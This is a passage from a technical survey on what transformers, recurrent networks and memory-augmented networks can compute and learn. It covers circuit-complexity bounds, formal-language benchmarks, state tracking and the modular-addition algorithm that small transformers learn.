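where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers for about 262,000. A fixed depth may therefore be no obstacle at the lengths a model meets in practice.

A transformer can use the same doubling to determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. Once it has computed which pairs are connected by paths of up to 4 steps, it can find paths of up to 8 steps by checking every possible midpoint. It needs a place to store each combination of start, midpoint and end, so Merrill and Sabharwal add n³ filler tokens, known as padding, for a network of n points. With 32 layers, this construction handles 128 points.

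They also tested what training can achieve, using the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are as hard to track as all 120. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%. For models of width 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the best runs followed

layers = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8

Each doubling of the length took about five more layers. At 24 layers, the fitted line gives a length of about 310. Width helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added about seven permutations, and the fitted line gives a length of 30 at a width of 1,024. These figures come from the most successful random seeds, so typical runs may do worse. The experiment did not measure length generalization, because the test sequences were no longer than those in training.

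### Exact limits

TC0 is an upper bound, so a problem's membership in it doesn't show that a transformer can solve the problem. Padding closes this gap by giving the transformer more positions in which to compute in parallel. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved exact matches between padded transformers and circuit classes:

| Precision of the numbers | Fixed number of layers | Layers repeated about (log n)ᵈ times |
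|---|---|---|
| Same at every length | AC0 | ACᵈ |
| Grows at least with log n | TC0 | TCᵈ |

ACᵈ and TCᵈ allow the same gates as AC0 and TC0, but their depth grows as (log n)ᵈ. The matches require each position to hold at least about log n bits in total, so with constant precision the vectors must grow with the input. Once precision reaches log n, more precision or width does not enlarge the classes. Softmax attention gives the same classes as averaging hard attention, which splits the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score and can therefore count, unlike the single-position attention in Hahn's proof.

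Transformers with constant precision and no padding or position encodings can compute much less. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Li and Cotterell that matches such transformers to a logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". This logic can express that an a comes somewhere before a b, but not parity.

### One step per symbol

A recurrent network with 120 states can solve the S5 task, which is to track the order of five items through a series of shuffles, by updating its state after each shuffle. A memory-augmented network can do the same without using its external memory. If TC0 differs from NC1, both networks can therefore solve a task that no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can.

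The advantage is reversed for some tasks that need a lot of work at each step. Suppose a machine receives two binary numbers one bit at a time, lowest bits first, and has to output each bit of their product before the next pair arrives. A bit of the product depends on many pairs of earlier bits and on the carries, but a tape machine can read only one cell per tape in each step. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) cites proofs from 1969 and 1974 that no fixed number of tapes is enough to keep up. He and Wu designed a memory machine that looks up past records by exact match, and showed that a machine with several tapes can simulate it at the same speed. Their machine therefore has the same limit, though it can multiply given more time.

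Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply two numbers. The school method adds up shifted copies of one number, and these circuits can add all the copies at once. Each bit of the product is therefore in TC0, and some padded transformer of fixed depth can compute it.

Neither class contains the other, again assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. The comparison is less exact for actual networks. If a tape machine could also take a step for each padding token, it would have time to multiply. The bound also doesn't transfer directly to a neural Turing machine with unlimited cells, because its content addressing compares the key with every cell in a single step.

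According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), fixed-depth models that combine attention with a suitable kind of recurrent layer can solve every problem in NC1, including S5, if they have enough padding.

### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Researchers have proved that both recurrent networks and transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any algorithm. These proofs are consistent with the limits above because they assume resources that a single pass with numbers of ordinary precision does not have.

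Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's 1995 proof for recurrent networks allows unlimited computation time and numerical precision. A single number can then hold a whole stack. If the stack is 0.35, the network pushes a 7 by dividing by 10 and adding 0.7, which gives 0.735. To pop it, the network multiplies by 10 and removes the 7 before the decimal point. A stack of 100 digits needs a number with 100 digits, but an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven. If each number has a fixed number of bits, a state vector of fixed size can take only finitely many values, so the network is a finite automaton.

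In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers with hard attention are Turing complete. Hahn points out that their proof lets the model generate and read back an unlimited number of tokens, so the number of sequential steps is not fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the early proofs also assumed infinite precision and placed no limit on what the feedforward parts could compute. With logarithmic precision and a single pass, transformers are instead subject to the TC0 bound.

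A network with external memory doesn't need to pack a stack into one number. He and Wu proved that a finite controller with unlimited memory can run any Turing machine, provided that it can keep working after the input ends and finds the right record every time. The neural Turing machine of 2014 had only 128 cells, so its memory was limited, and its focus could blur, so it could not guarantee exact lookup.

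## Transformers and memory networks tested on the same tasks (from 2022)

Proofs about circuits and tapes show what a network can compute with some setting of its weights, but not what it will learn in training. To compare what different designs learn, Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, of which four were regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive.

The main comparison covered a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a recurrent network with a stack, one with a tape, and a five-layer transformer. Each model trained for a million steps on strings of 1 to 40 symbols. It read the whole input, followed by one blank token for each symbol of the answer, and had to fill in the blanks. The score was the percentage of correct answer symbols, averaged over test lengths from 41 to 500. Delétang and colleagues reported the best result from ten random seeds and three learning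 rates, and counted 90% or more as success. For the transformer, they also chose the best of five ways of handling position.

| Task | Guessing | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Stack | Tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversal | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplication | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
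| Binary multiplication | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Bucket sort | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The simple recurrent, stack and tape networks roughly follow the Chomsky hierarchy. The simple recurrent network solved all four regular tasks and no others. Adding a stack let it solve reversal and two other context-free tasks, and the tape network also solved four context-sensitive ones.

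The transformer's results do not follow this order. The only regular task it solved amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols are equal. Its accuracy was close to chance on parity and simple arithmetic modulo 5. Yet it succeeded at bucket sort, a context-sensitive task on which the stack and tape networks both fell short.

Bucket sort is easier than its rank suggests because the input contains only five different digits. A network can count how often each one occurs and write them out in order. An attention head that gives every position the same weight computes the share of each digit directly, and an LSTM can keep counts in its state. Researchers later explained much of the transformer's pattern of results with C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting.

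A task about moving around a ring of five positions showed a weakness of counting by shares. The input lists steps forward, steps back and pauses, and the network must give the final position. The transformer scored 61.9%, against 20% for guessing. Delétang and colleagues found from its attention weights that the first layer computes the share of each kind of step. As with parity, one more step forward always changes the answer, but it shifts these shares less as the list grows. In the last layer, the activations for the five answers formed separate clusters at length 20 but merged on longer inputs. An off-by-one count does less damage in sorting, where it makes only a few symbols of the answer wrong.

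No network learned to multiply. Delétang and colleagues explain that multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, while their networks could take only a fixed number of steps per token. That explanation fits the tape network better than the transformer, because some fixed-depth transformers can compute every bit of a product when their input is padded.

The stack network's activations show that it reversed strings by pushing every symbol and then popping them all. On parity, which needs no stack, it never pushed anything. It learned to reverse strings longer than those in training only if the training strings were long enough. It failed when they had fewer than ten symbols, probably because it had memorized the few short cases.

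Results varied considerably between runs, which the best scores don't show. The tape network averaged 90.0% over its seeds on duplication but 74.3% on addition. The transformer averaged 35.7% on bucket sort, far below its best run. Larger transformers did no better overall. Delétang and colleagues tried up to 25 layers and ten million training steps, and the score on reversal stayed between 50% and 62%.

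### Positions the network has never met

Delétang and colleagues attributed many of the transformer's failures to unfamiliar position encodings. A year later, largely the same team tested this idea in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023). They kept the tasks but changed how symbols get their positions. For each training batch, they randomly drew different numbers between 1 and 2,048, one for each symbol in a string, and sorted them. A string of four symbols might get the positions 17, 402, 958 and 1,733 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These numbers preserve the order of the symbols and expose a network trained on short strings to large positions.

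The table gives the best score over all encodings, with ordinary and with random positions. In the missing-symbol task, the input is a string written twice with one symbol hidden, and the network must output that symbol.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing symbol | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Bucket sort | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Duplication | 52.8 | 75.1 |
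| Binary addition | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Parity | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2 | 52.1 |

Unfamiliar positions therefore explain most of the failure on reversal but not the failure on parity. The 51.9% for parity came from a transformer without position encoding, so unfamiliar positions could not have affected it.

Random positions don't remove every difference between long inputs and the training inputs either. Forty numbers drawn from 2,048 are about 50 apart on average, while 500 numbers are only about 4 apart. Another obstacle, according to Ruoss and colleagues, is that attention becomes less focused as inputs grow. If the right position scores 5 points above every other position, the softmax formula gives it 79% of the weight among 40 positions but only 23% among 500.

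Training on short strings with random positions was also faster. On the missing-symbol task, it passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than ordinary training on strings of up to 500 symbols. But one has to choose the largest position in advance, and if it is much too large, training may not cover enough of the range. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) reports better results on unseen lengths when positions are fractional values drawn from a continuous range instead of whole numbers from a fixed list.

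### One pass for the transformer, a jump for the tape

The transformer in the main comparison filled in all the blanks in a single pass, so it couldn't use one answer symbol to work out the next. Language models generate one token at a time and use the earlier tokens as input for the next. When Delétang and colleagues trained transformers this way, the best score rose from 52.8% to 100% on duplication and from 54.3% to 69.0% on addition, but fell from 62.3% to 53.5% on reversal and from 91.9% to 40.4% on bucket sort.

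They suspect that duplication became easy because the next symbol to copy is always the same distance back, equal to the length of the string. In reversal, this distance grows by two with every symbol written. They attribute the drop in sorting to the mask that hides later positions. The transformer's scores therefore depend on the format of the answer as well as on the model's design.

The tape network had help that the other networks lacked. Besides moving one cell at a time, its head could jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, which the software supplied. In some runs, the network also received extra tokens, up to twice the input's length, which gave it time to rearrange its memory before answering.

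The trained network used both on duplication. Given the string aaba, it wrote the symbols to the tape one by one, then combined a jump with a write to duplicate the string in memory. It then jumped back to the start and idled until the answer was due. The perfect score on duplication may therefore be partly due to a move that happens to suit the task. But a memory network can solve duplication without that move. He and Wu solved both duplication and addition with a memory of cyclic clocks that advance at most two places at a time or return to the start.

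### Judging strings instead of producing them

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object to the kind of task that Delétang and colleagues used, in which networks turn one string into another. The machines of the Chomsky hierarchy instead recognize languages, which means they accept the strings that belong to a language and reject all others. A similar hierarchy exists for functions that turn one string into another, but theorists understand it less well.

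Butoi and colleagues therefore trained networks to decide, for each of 18 languages, whether a string belongs to it. For reversal, the network should accept 001#100 and reject 001#101. Half of all examples belonged to the language. For the others, the researchers drew a random string half of the time and otherwise changed a few symbols in a correct string, which makes the errors harder to spot. For each language, they trained on 10,000 examples of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

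The transformer again did worse than the recurrent networks on most languages. The best of 40 transformers reached 60% on parity, while the best simple recurrent network and the best LSTM scored 100%. The only languages that any design recognized perfectly were regular ones and the language of strings with more 1s than 0s.

At least one ranking reversed between the two studies. On a task equivalent to comparing a string's first and last symbols, Delétang and colleagues' transformers averaged 68% and their recurrent networks 100%. In Butoi and colleagues' recognition version, with validation strings no longer than those in training, transformers averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and simple recurrent networks 60%. Butoi and colleagues also used several layers and different training settings, so the change of task may not be the only cause.

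Recognition scores can also overstate what a network has learned. All three designs reached 92% on binary multiplication, which no network in the earlier study could carry out. Errors on addition suggest how this is possible. The recurrent networks misclassified only sums with the right format and the wrong result, exactly the errors a network would make if it checked only the format. Such a network would still accept the correct half of the examples and reject nearly all the random strings, scoring about 75% before counting any edited strings it rejects.

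The study did not include networks with a stack or a tape, so it neither supports nor weakens the results for external memory. Its transformers used ordinary sinusoidal positional encodings, which were among the weaker options in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues.

### A neural Turing machine that trains in parallel

The tape network of 2022 was still slow to train, like the neural Turing machine it resembles. Faria and Candido Junior removed the two parts of the neural Turing machine that make it work step by step, content addressing and the recurrent controller. Without content addressing, the heads in their parallelizable version move without first searching the memory. Without a recurrent controller, the current token alone determines how the heads shift and what they write, although in the experiments a simple parallelizable recurrent layer first adds some information about earlier tokens.

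All the shifts are then known before the memory is touched, and the network can combine them in any grouping, as with a series of shuffles. The same holds for writing. Each number v in memory changes at each step by a rule of the form

v′ = αv + β

where α says how much of the old content survives and β is the new content. Two such steps in a row make a single step of the same form:

α₂(α₁v + β₁) + β₂ = (α₂α₁)v + (α₂β₁ + β₂)

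The network can therefore merge the writing steps in pairs too. It took 0.28 seconds on a sequence of 65,536 vectors, compared with 5.2 seconds for the standard neural Turing machine.

The network has no controller state, so it keeps track of its progress by writing tokens and reading them back. To compute parity, it writes the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on to the end. For 1011, it writes odd, odd, even, odd. To write each new entry, it needs only the previous entry and the next input symbol.

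Inspection of a model trained on parity suggests that one write head stores the symbols in consecutive cells as the input arrives, and that a read head goes through those cells in the same order while the model produces its answer.

Faria and Candido Junior tested the standard neural Turing machine, its parallelizable version, transformers and LSTMs on six tasks. Every model wrote its output one token at a time, and the output included intermediate results for parity, the ring of five positions and modular arithmetic. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

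The best runs of both neural Turing machines scored 1.00 on all six tasks. The best transformers scored between 0.21 on reversal and 0.65 on duplication, with 0.27 on parity. The LSTMs scored 0.14 or below, even on parity, which they had solved perfectly in the 2022 comparison. Parity was harder for them here because they had to write out every intermediate parity after the input had ended, which requires remembering the whole string. In the 2022 comparison they only had to give the final parity, so they could forget each bit after using it.

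The parallelizable version was perfect in 55% of its runs, compared with 35% for the standard machine. But it failed more abruptly, often dropping to zero accuracy somewhere between lengths 70 and 120, and its average was slightly lower, at 0.93 compared with 0.97. The parallelizable version has no sharpening step. At test time it only sets shift weights below 0.01 to zero, which may not always stop errors from building up.

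These scores cannot be compared directly with those of Delétang and colleagues, because they measure exact match rather than per-token accuracy. A network that gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would score 99% per token, but its exact match on outputs of 100 tokens would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Guessing on binary outputs gives 50% per token and practically zero on exact match. The transformer's 0.65 on duplication is therefore much better than the 52.8% in the earlier table. The test lengths also differ, with one study stopping at 120 symbols and the other at 500.

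Faria and Candido Junior also tried four ways of handling position in the transformers, but not random positions, which had already worked. These might have brought the transformers closer, at least on reversal. Moreover, the parallel design is faster only when the whole sequence is available, as in training. It still generates answers one token at a time.

### When the memory network does worse

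A comparison from October 2026 is less favourable to external memory. Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, introduced a recurrent network with separate short-term and long-term memories, which a small transformer updates at every step. They compared it with older designs, including the differentiable neural computer and an ordinary transformer.

The transformer copied 100 vectors with almost no error, and the differentiable neural computer had a small error. Both were nearly perfect at associative recall. In sorting 20 items by priority, the differentiable neural computer had an error of 0.014 and the transformer 0.027. The transformer failed at parity, which almost all the other networks learned. Regan and colleagues note that the transformer has a strong advantage on such tasks because it can access the entire input at any time, while the recurrent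 networks have limited memory.

All these tests used lengths within the training range, but Regan and colleagues also tested sorting on longer lists. They trained the networks on lists of 4 to 16 items and asked for the four items with the lowest priority values, in order. On lists of 50 items, the differentiable neural computer got 55.8% of the output bits right, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. The new network got 72.1% right, so it had not learned a reliable sorting procedure either.

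The differentiable neural computer had 26 memory cells in this test. A network could handle a list of any length by keeping only the four best items so far. A network that stores every item can succeed on lists of 16 but runs out of cells on lists of 50, which may partly explain the result. Faria and Candido Junior had enlarged the memory of their neural Turing machines before testing them on longer inputs. They also reported the best of ten runs for each task, whereas Regan and colleagues averaged three runs.

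## How transformers follow a changing state (from 2022)

In the 2022 comparison, transformers failed two tasks that require state tracking, parity and the ring of five positions. In both, each input changes a current state, and the answer depends on the final state. A recurrent network can make one update per input, but a transformer with 12 layers can't make 100 updates one after another in a single pass. If it still gives the right answer, it must be using a method that takes fewer sequential steps.

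Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this problem for finite automata. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. They also limit the width of the layers, because a network of unlimited width could store the answer to every input. For example, with three possible swaps at each step, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, sequences of 100 swaps.

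### Combining updates in pairs

The pairwise merging already described for shuffles is a shortcut that works for every finite automaton. Each position stores a change of state instead of a state. For example, suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through eight swaps, each of which exchanges the left pair, the right pair or the two ends. The table shows each merged change as the order it produces from ABC, so BCA means that the first object moves to the end.

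| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | left | right | ends | left | right | left | left | right |
| Recurrent network, order after each step | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | CBA | CAB |
| Transformer, round 1 | | BCA | | BCA | | CAB | | BCA |
| Transformer, round 2 | | | | CAB | | | | ABC |
| Transformer, round 3 | | | | | | | | CAB |

The recurrent network takes eight steps. In round 1, the transformer merges swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time. In round 2, it merges the results in pairs, and swaps 5 to 8 cancel out. Round 3 gives CAB, the same order as the recurrent network.

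The transformer does this at all positions so that it can report the state after every swap. In round r, each position merges its own change with the one stored 2ʳ⁻¹ places back. The first three rounds look back 1, 2 and 4 places, so together they cover eight updates. Liu and colleagues proved that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's later construction. The attention layers need a width proportional to the number of states, and the MLPs need one proportional to the square of that number.

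### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Transformers can simulate some automata on longer inputs without extra layers. Parity is one, because it reduces to a count. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a similar method for three objects in a row. Swapping the ends has the same effect as rotating the row one place to the left, from ABC to BCA, and then swapping the left pair. Swapping the right pair has the same effect as rotating the row one place to the right and then swapping the left pair. Each left-pair swap reverses the direction of all later rotations.

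A network can therefore score a left swap as 0, an ends swap as 1 and a right swap as −1, and alternately add and subtract the scores. For the eight swaps in the table, this gives

0 − (−1) + 1 − 0 + (−1) − 0 + 0 − (−1) = 2

Two rotations to the left turn ABC into CAB, as before. An attention head can add up all the terms at once, and an MLP can take the remainder after division by 3, since three rotations restore the original order. If the inputs also include rotations, the sign of each term depends on whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, so the network has to compute that parity first.

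Liu and colleagues generalized this with the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks automata down into simpler parts. An automaton is solvable if it needs only counters that wrap around and memory units that inputs can overwrite. The number of layers required for a solvable automaton depends on its number of states but not on the input length. However, the layers may have to be extremely wide, and the MLPs also widen as the input gets longer because they store the remainder for every possible count. The automaton that tracks five objects (S5) is not solvable, so no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length if TC0 differs from NC1.

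Attention sometimes does better than the theorem suggests. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line and stays put when a move would take it past an end. To track the marker's position, the network only has to find when it was last at an end and add up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues showed that two layers are enough for a line of any length if the network has an extra operation for taking a maximum.

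### What training finds

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such shortcuts by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the one that tracks five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complex automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell.

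These transformers learned parity, among other tasks. Unlike those in the 2022 comparison, they received the correct state after every input during training, which probably helped. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states in five-object tracking, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs remained accurate. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote the task as code in which print statements reveal parts of the state. Transformers still failed, but some linear recurrent networks succeeded.

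The learned shortcuts were less accurate on unusual inputs. Transformers trained on parity with equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average lost accuracy when the share of 1s changed. A random string of 100 bits contains between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, so a network that counts the 1s and looks up the parity gets almost no training on a count of 80. Accuracy was poor on such rare counts. It also dropped on longer strings, and shifting the positions at random during training helped only partly. LSTMs made no errors in either test. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state and favour recent tokens also made no errors. This method turns the task back into one update per step.

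In a model trained on the line with two ends, one attention head spread its attention evenly, as a head that counts would, and others attended to the most recent contact with an end. These patterns match the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues did not change the heads' activations to test whether the model's answers depended on them.

### Two procedures in trained transformers

Li and colleagues did carry out such interventions. They trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models had already learned from ordinary text, while others started with random weights. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement.

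Most of the models learned one of two procedures. Some combined updates in pairs, as in the table. Others first computed parity, which is whether the whole sequence of rearrangements amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. These models then found the right order among the rest by combining updates in pairs. Li and colleagues saw no sign of models that made one update per layer. No model used the fixed-depth method in full, even for three objects, where it would have been enough.

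To tell the procedures apart, Li and colleagues ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, they copied the activations for the first k positions from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the example with eight updates, the information about the first update that the final answer needs is at position 1 at the start, position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. If a model combines updates in pairs, the k needed to change the answer must therefore grow exponentially with depth, and Li and colleagues found that it did.

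In the parity-first models, k again had to grow exponentially when the two sequences being compared led to orders of the same parity. When the parities differed, copying a prefix after roughly layers 3 to 5 left the answer with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the parity from elsewhere.

Linear probes gave matching results. In both groups of models, deeper layers held the states for exponentially longer sequences. A probe could recover parity from the early layers only in the parity-first models. These models also had attention heads that mostly attended to odd rearrangements. One such head gave them more weight at 90% of the sequence lengths examined, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in a pairwise model. The evidence for the role of these heads comes only from their attention patterns, whereas patching also supports the exponential growth and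 the early computation of parity. Even the patching results don't prove that a model follows the idealized procedure exactly, since a different procedure could produce the same results.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The pairwise models usually generalized better. The parity-first models still got the parity of the answer right at lengths where they got the order wrong. Li and colleagues also trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences, and all five learned to handle 25 rearrangements. The two pairwise models could then handle 50 without further training, but the three parity-first models could not.

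Which procedure a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended towards pairwise combination if they had been pretrained on text and towards parity first if they had not. The order of the training examples could also affect which procedure a model learned. Li and colleagues could steer models towards either procedure by adding an earlier training stage. Models that first trained to predict parity learned the parity-first procedure, while models that first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics learned the pairwise one. Training on random documents had no such effect. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the broader question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or pairwise combination.

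### Language models that look up the answer

Language models trained on ordinary text may not use either procedure. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave three such models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

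Tang and colleagues used linear probes to look for the boxes' contents at the last token in CodeLlama-13B. Probes that predicted which box held an object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did not find that box's earlier contents in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies a box. This conclusion rests on probes alone, which could miss states that the model stores in another form.

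Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the task explains the difference from the models trained on permutations. "Move the watch to Box A" names both the object and its new location, so the model can ignore all earlier moves of the watch. Patching experiments on GPT-2 XL by Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, are consistent with this. The influential attention heads they identified in the later layers attended to the destination in the last relevant move. Looking up the last move doesn't work if two people swap whatever they are holding, because the text doesn't say which objects they swapped.

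Removing an object is harder to handle by lookup. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks the object as removed, and that a probe could read this mark at both the object's name and the box number. The probe was more accurate at the box number, but erasing the mark there did not change the answer. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, so the mark that affects the answer is attached to the object rather than to a particular box.

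This finding predicts specific errors. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, nothing should change. CodeLlama-13B still left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 66% and 59% of these errors, respectively. The original test could not reveal these errors because each object appeared in only one box and the text removed it only from that box.

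### Where tracking breaks down

Models that answer without writing intermediate steps can lose track of a changing state after only a few swaps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models on descriptions of three people swapping what they hold. Llama 3 70B was always right after zero or one swap, but its accuracy fell to 58% after two and 38% after three, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The stronger GPT-4o scored at least 96% after one to ten swaps on a related task about people changing places in a line. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), most of the vision-language models were nearly perfect on videos without swaps, much worse after one swap, and soon close to guessing as the number of swaps grew.

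In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) attribute such failures to the direction in which information flows. If a model computes each new state from the previous one, the new state can appear only in a deeper layer than the previous state. Early layers at later positions can't use it, and the model eventually runs out of layers. Pairwise combination delays this problem, but a model first has to learn to do it.

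The errors also take different forms. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that as the number of steps grew, ChatGPT more often kept earlier mistakes and changed states that the latest step had not mentioned. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found that Gemma-4-26B lost track of four objects after three or more swaps. It could still report the last swap and use a state supplied in the prompt, so it had not simply misread the text.

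Dai and Fan then tested whether the model's activations carry a state that differs from the text. In histories with two swaps, they replaced the activations at the last swap with those from a different history. Depending on the test, 28 to 59% of the answers about locations then matched the other history, compared with 13 to 39% after a control edit. The model still reported the swaps as the text described them. This is causal evidence that the activations at the last swap carry part of the state, although the effect is modest and was measured in only one model. It also suggests that language models have ways of handling changes other than the parallel lookup in the box task.

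Tracking whether a lock is open or closed after a series of toggles is another parity problem. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked Qwen3-8B which files in a small file system were locked. They measured how often the model gave a locked file a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, where 50% is chance. Without written reasoning, the model scored 99% when no toggle followed the last stated value, but 28% after an odd number of toggles. A score so far below chance means the model tended to give the outdated value. Reasoning before answering raised the 28% to 77%.

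Probes can make such a failure look smaller than it is. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a probe could recover the latest value from the final layer of Qwen and Llama models even when the model gave an old one. Mouseli and Moayedi used patching to check whether a model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file depend on the same information, in cases where both followed the outdated value. Copying activations from the earlier history at one layer accounted for 81% of the effect on the decision, while the answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question. Asking a model about the state, or probing for it, may therefore not reveal what its next action depends on.

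## How small transformers add on a circle (from 2023)

Researchers have explained the algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition more completely than the state-tracking procedures above, partly because they can check it on every possible input. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

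In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these questions and tested it on the rest. The model reads two numbers and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It soon got every training question right, while its test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

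This long delay between perfect training scores and good test scores is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in two-layer transformers in 2022. Some researchers suspected the transformer design caused it, but others then found it in simpler networks, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts.

### From numbers to angles

The trained transformer places the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle. Its embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector, maps each number *a* to the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, just as adding 113 to a number leaves its remainder after division by 113 unchanged.

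The network has only the coordinates of the two numbers, not their angles, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products between them. Attention can multiply because a head scales each value vector by a weight that itself depends on the input. The output weights then give every candidate answer c the score

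cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct remainder scores highest.

For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 with a modulus of 7. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart on the circle. The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of 1. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates at frequencies 1 and 2.

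| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, leads by only 0.38. Adding the scores from frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the candidates 0 and 2 lie further from 1 on the circle at that frequency.

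A larger modulus makes extra frequencies more important. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of less than 0.002 over the best wrong answer. The main model that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's output scores. To test whether the model depended on these waves, they removed them from the scores one at a time. Each removal greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing every frequency except these five reduced the loss by 70%.

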